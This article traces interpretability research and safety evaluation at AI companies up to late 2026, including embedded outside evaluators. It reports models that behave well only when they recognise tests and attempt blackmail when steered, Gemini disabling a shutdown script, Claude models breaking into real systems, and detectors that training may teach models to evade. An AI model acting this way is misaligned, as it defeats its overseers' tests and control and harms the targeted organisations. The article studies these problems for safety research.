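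In 2026 OpenAI explored buying the start-up Goodfire. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*, Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches that summer. A price of $5 billion would have been four times Goodfire's valuation in February. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable without being acquired.

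### Outside researchers inside OpenAI

The two companies did agree to work together. In September 2026, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire, Apollo Research, Transluce and METR, which evaluates what AI systems can do, as the first four organisations to send people in.

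Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside OpenAI. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists what they will look for, including whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Apollo plans two public reports, but it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

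Transluce agreed to a six-week pilot, starting in early December, to examine OpenAI's tests for deception and other misbehaviour. Its staff can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally and can read the models' unedited written reasoning. Transluce takes no payment, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version.

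Goodfire's role is the most relevant to interpretability, but it is also the least like an independent inspection. Its researchers will use the company's platform to examine models' internals and help monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the primary audience in the text Mowshowitz quotes, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work, which seems fair, though the work may still make OpenAI's models safer. But OpenAI recently considered buying Goodfire, and Anthropic has invested in it, so Goodfire is poorly placed to give the public an impartial judgement of either company.

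Safety researchers also complained that the access fell well short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for such arrangements and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time. It also said that assessors could ask to speak to employees it had not already approved.

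These terms are still better than those outside interpretability researchers have usually had with a leading commercial model. But OpenAI decides who gets access and what they may see, and researchers elsewhere cannot repeat the work. In September 2026 Ai2, a nonprofit AI institute, described how Goodfire had also done research using Ai2's fully open system for the later stages of training, in which a model learns from examples of better and worse answers. Goodfire predicted how the training would change a model's behaviour, traced unwanted behaviour back to individual examples and tested targeted fixes. Anyone can download the same materials and try to reproduce the result.

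## What the research was meant to do for safety, 2019 to 2026

Many of the people who took up this work, and many who paid for it, hoped it would make powerful AI systems safer, but they had different ideas about how. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) is one of the first detailed accounts of how it might help. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, wrote the post after long discussions with Olah, who led OpenAI's Clarity team at the time. Hubinger warned that the post was his own interpretation of Olah's views.

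### Four uses for an understood network

Olah cared most about auditing, in which developers would inspect a system before releasing it and, if it had learned something dangerous, discard it and train another. Hubinger added that audits could help a lot as long as the system was not actively trying to deceive the tools. The Clarity team measured its progress with a game. One researcher secretly changed a network, for example so that it labelled any picture of a dog and a cat together as a rifle. Another had to identify the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. Anthropic's auditing game of 2025 applied the same idea to a language model.

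Olah also hoped engineers would work out why a network succeeded and use that to design the next one. They mostly tried many changes and kept whatever raised a score. He suggested that someone who has only seen bridges made by piling up wood might not realise what there is to worry about in a bigger bridge. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts gives examples of understanding that led to better designs. The discovery of induction heads, for example, led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. But this made models more capable, not necessarily safer. Olah had accepted in 2019 that interpretability would probably speed up AI progress, and was betting that the benefits would outweigh this.

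Interpretability might also improve training, because developers could reward a model for how it reached an answer as well as for the answer itself. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, by Olah and his co-authors, had already warned that a model trained this way might learn to look right in the researchers' tools while still working in some other way.

The most unusual proposal was "microscope AI", in which people would train a network to predict data, extract what it had learned, and act on that knowledge themselves. A linguist, for example, could learn about languages from the network behind Google Translate instead of only using it to translate. Olah thought people would probably choose agents, systems that take actions themselves, over microscopes, and AI companies did go on to build agents. Goodfire's search for markers of Alzheimer's disease in another company's model is close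 to what Olah had in mind.

All of this depended on how much of a network people could understand, and Olah was more optimistic about that than many safety researchers. He thought that with enough effort, even if it meant inspecting every neuron, people could turn a network into readable code, though the code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. He also expected networks to become easier to interpret as they improved, until they reached roughly human ability and began to use concepts that people would find alien. Later evidence from image networks is mixed. Zimmermann and colleagues found that scale alone did not make networks easier to interpret, but Cammarata's modernised network was much easier to interpret.

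### Nineteen theories and a complete inventory

*A longlist of theories of impact for interpretability* (Nanda, 2022) listed 19 ways the research might reduce the risk from AI. They included finding misaligned systems, gathering evidence on whether feared dangers are real, helping developers cooperate, improving human feedback, and intervening during training before a model becomes deceptive. Researchers did not agree on which mattered most.

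These purposes require very different amounts of understanding:

| Purpose | What researchers need |
|---|---|
| Show that a feared problem can occur | one convincing example |
| Explain a misbehaviour that someone has noticed | the causes of that behaviour |
| Find problems that nobody has noticed | tools that rarely miss one |
| Show that a model has no dangerous mechanism | every feature, and how the features combine |

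Elhage and colleagues wanted a complete list of features so that they could rule out dangerous mechanisms, an idea they called enumerative safety. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) described the team's work on superposition as laying the foundation for its longer-term hopes. But the feature dictionaries of 2024 were far from complete, so they could not be used to show that a model contained nothing dangerous.

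### The objections of 2023

Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, published a series of critical posts in February 2023. He thought people should judge interpretability tools by whether they help engineers solve real problems. By that standard, he argued, the field had achieved little, because researchers mostly explained toy networks or simple behaviours they had picked themselves, and rarely compared their tools with alternatives. Casper also trained two small networks on labels that followed secret rules, and challenged researchers to work out the rules. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn had solved both by May. Their work showed that the methods could recover an unknown algorithm, but only in networks far smaller than any commercial model, so most of Casper's criticism still applied.

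In August, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) attacked the purposes themselves in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He started from Nanda's list, and both Nanda and Casper commented on the draft. He deliberately overstated some claims to provoke discussion of specific points. He argued that nobody can judge whether a feature is dangerous by looking at it alone. A feature that responds to guns might belong to a system that plans shootings or to one that screens luggage, and a dangerous plan might combine features that each look harmless. He also thought that using interpretability to audit models for deception was out of reach.

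The first argument is a strong one against searching a list of features for bad ones. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers gave a similar warning about their deception features. Defenders can reply that they also want to know how features connect, and that a circuit could show whether the gun feature leads to an alarm or to an attack. But researchers would then need the circuits as well as the list, which is a larger task.

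Sceptics also doubted that partial success would be worth much, since interpretability might have to explain nearly everything about a model before it could help with safety. Events in 2025 gave better evidence on this question than anyone had in 2023.

### Amodei's deadline

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared the tool he wanted to an MRI scanner. Developers would scan a model for lying, power-seeking or weaknesses to jailbreaks, retrain it, and scan it again to see whether the retraining had worked, as a doctor might scan a patient before and after drug treatment.

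Amodei argued that behavioural tests could not replace interpretability. He said that looking for deception by talking to a model was a bit like asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which might reveal something but is unreliable. He also thought that looking inside models might settle the dispute about how serious the danger is, since researchers had never caught a model "red-handed" in deceitful thoughts outside artificial settings.

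Dario Amodei said he would bet strongly that researchers would have a dependable scanner for very advanced AI within five to ten years. But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, well before the scanner was ready. He therefore wanted more people to work on interpretability. He also wanted to restrict chip exports to China, so that democracies could gain a lead of a year or two and use part of it to get the scanner working.

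Nanda argued the next month that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI. He reasoned that researchers who understand only part of a model cannot rule out deception in the rest, and that their tools leave errors nobody can explain. He offered no reliable alternative and recommended using interpretability as one safeguard among several.

Combining safeguards helps more when they miss different models. Suppose an inspection of activations and a test of behaviour each miss 10% of deceptive models. If their failures are independent, only 1% of deceptive models pass both, but if they miss the same models, 10% do. Inspecting activations therefore helps most when it catches deceptive models that behave well in tests, even if it misses many others.

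It is also hard to tell whether anyone has met Amodei's goal. In an auditing game, the organisers plant the problem, so they know whether the auditors found it. Nobody has a list of all the problems in a real model, so nobody can calculate what share of them the tools detect. Planted problems can give an estimate, but problems that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find.

### The tests that Sonnet recognised

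In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained the new approach with a case from Anthropic, which Nanda also used to open a talk on the change.

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour, and the rate of misbehaviour fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it did. If a model would misbehave in a share m of these situations when it believed they were real, and it recognises a share r of them as tests and behaves well in those, the researchers observe

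observed rate = m × (1 − r).

When r is 1, the observed rate is zero whatever m is, so the tests provide no information about how the model would behave in real use.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic tried to suppress Sonnet's recognition that it was being tested. They computed a steering vector for "this is a test" from contrasting prompts and subtracted it from Sonnet's activations during the tests. Sonnet then misbehaved about 8% of the time. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders, which researchers had spent years developing, did not produce a better one.

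The 8% is a rough estimate. It may be too low, because the steering only partly suppressed Sonnet's awareness of tests, or too high, because the steering might also have directly caused some bad behaviour. Lindsey's team found several vectors that stopped Sonnet from mentioning tests without leading it to attempt blackmail, so they could not tell what the steering had changed just from the lack of such remarks. Still, the experiment showed that the original 0% was misleading, even though the researchers did not know how Sonnet recognised a test. This is good evidence that interpretability can be useful before it explains nearly everything.

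### Proxy tasks and simple methods

Google DeepMind's team wanted a way to notice when its research was not making progress. A project starts from what the team calls a North Star, a goal that would help AGI go well, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when tested. Researchers can't experiment on future models yet, so they choose a proxy task that they can score on an existing model, such as suppressing Sonnet's awareness that it is being tested. If success on the task would not convince them that they were closer to the goal, they should choose another task.

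The team thought it had made this mistake with sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024 it worked on improving their accuracy and sparsity without finding out what the improvements were useful for, and it learned more once it tested the autoencoders as classifiers.

Researchers should also try the simplest methods first and invent new ones only when those fail. In one study, researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that the computer would shut down before it had finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they added that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied, so they did not need to look at its activations.

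The approach leaves room for work on internals where simpler methods fail. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, whom the team supervised, studied training data in which every example contained a misleading cue. They wanted to keep a model from learning the cue, but without changing the data. After several ideas failed, they tried removing the parts of the activations that represented unwanted concepts while the model trained. This could prevent emergent misalignment, among other things. The method came close to Olah's 2019 hope of improving training, and it did not reward the model for scoring well on an interpretability tool. However, the researchers had to identify the unwanted concepts.

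The DeepMind team had changed course partly because it was disappointed with its methods. Dictionaries left errors that showed no sign of disappearing, and backup components made patching results hard to interpret. Another reason was that newer models recognised tests, exploited loopholes and showed hints of scheming, so researchers could study behaviour that earlier models did not have. These models also reasoned at length and used tools, which most existing interpretability techniques handled badly. The team called full reverse engineering "one bet among several" and did not rule out that it would succeed one day.

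Lindsey agreed with much of this, but was wary of choosing a task too early. The Sonnet work began when the team wondered how the model would behave if they steered it towards thinking it was in real use. A proxy task could have spoiled that experiment. If the researchers had tried to maximise the rate of misbehaviour, they might have picked a vector that made Sonnet behave badly for an unrelated reason. The DeepMind team accepted the point, but thought most researchers lacked Lindsey's advantages, which included early access to new models.

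### The defence of full understanding

Leo Gao, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI, defended the older aim the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). Gao compared pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values. A programmer who switches to a proper debugger, which shows everything the program is doing, often discovers several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argued that people who understand why a safety method works can tell when it is about to stop working, whereas someone who changes a program's settings until a fault disappears cannot tell when it will return. AGI will probably differ a great deal from the models researchers can test today.

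Gao agreed that a field needs measurable progress, but thought work toward full understanding could provide it. Researchers can replace a model's activations with ones predicted from written explanations, or disable everything outside a proposed circuit, and measure how much performance the model loses. Every method currently scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so Gao recommended starting with weaker ones and tightening them. As a sign of progress, Gao noted that OpenAI's sparse models used about half a dozen neurons and attention channels for tasks roughly as complex as GPT-2's choice of a name, whereas every attention head in GPT-2's name circuit has 64 channels. The newer circuits also passed a slightly stricter test of faithfulness. However, OpenAI trained those models to be simple, and Gao's next target was a readable version of GPT-1, a model from 2018.

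A commenter on the post doubted that the goal made sense, arguing that a model contains more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. Even answering one question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. If Gao would settle for answers that were more dependable but not certain, the commenter saw little reason to call the work ambitious instead of pragmatic. The commenter still wanted researchers to pursue most of Gao's projects.

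Another commenter gave what may be the best argument for Gao's side. With many pragmatic methods, developers detect a signal of bad behaviour, for example by using a probe for deception, and then change the model until the signal disappears. This can teach the model to hide the signal. Choosing among finished models by their probe scores creates less pressure to hide it than training against the probe, but still creates some. Someone who understood the mechanism behind the deception could instead correct its cause.

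Proxy tasks can also mislead researchers. The DeepMind team gave the example of a lie detector that responds only to thoughts like "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a test set and miss every strategic deception. The team advised researchers to keep looking for such gaps, but denied that pursuing high scores has to come at the expense of understanding. A proxy task can require a prediction that only someone with the right explanation would get right, such as which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving its user. This is a good answer to the complaint that proxy tasks are too narrow, but a weaker answer to Gao's concern about future models, because a method can pass every test on Sonnet 4.5 and fail on a successor that works differently.

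Some researchers have since become more hopeful about fully understanding neural networks. Cammarata wrote in October 2026 that the outlook for the field may be far better than he had feared, partly because AI agents can now run large numbers of experiments on neurons. His evidence that most neurons are readable is still disputed.

### Audits, break-ins and Anthropic's new priorities

By 2026 Anthropic was using interpretability to help check new models before release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, used their natural language autoencoders in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and checked the findings with independent methods. Google DeepMind searched transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro and found some awareness of tests and odd expressions of frustration, such as "My trust in reality is fading".

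Other work checked whether safety measures had worked as intended. Shone and Dunlap examined models that had undergone "unlearning", training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining individual neurons helped them show how. Someone who tested the models only by asking them questions could have mistaken hidden knowledge for removed knowledge.

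Investigators also had real incidents to explain. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covered four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had connected them to the internet. An initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases but missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million it flagged. The review found no other cases as serious.

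Those searches were done on text and didn't require interpretability. But a transcript may not be enough to tell whether a model believed it was attacking a simulation or suspected the target was real, and the answer affects what needs to be fixed.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) gave such investigations as one reason for a change in the team's work. The team's main focus had been a long-term attempt to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and explaining how the components interact. Over the previous year, it had shifted towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned thinking that a model does not put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. It also continues basic research on how models think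 and how their training generalises, but it works at several levels of abstraction and no longer has to start from the smallest components.

Another reason was that developers may be losing their easiest way of monitoring models, which is to read the reasoning that models write before answering. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As models leave more of their thinking unwritten, developers have a greater need for tools that read activations. The DeepMind team's advice to begin with simple methods is also less useful for such models, since the shutdown study worked only because Gemini had written down what confused it.

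Lindsey also wanted to predict how future training would affect a model's alignment. These needs arose from better models and real incidents, and would have existed even if the long-term programme had gone well. The DeepMind team, by contrast, openly cited disappointing results as well as new opportunities. But urgency probably does not fully explain Anthropic's change. A nearly complete account of a model's mechanisms would have been excellent for these investigations, so a team that expected to have one within 18 months would have had little reason to change direction. Anthropic's attribution graphs had worked well on only a minority of prompts, and later, less resource-intensive methods were already revealing problems in audits.
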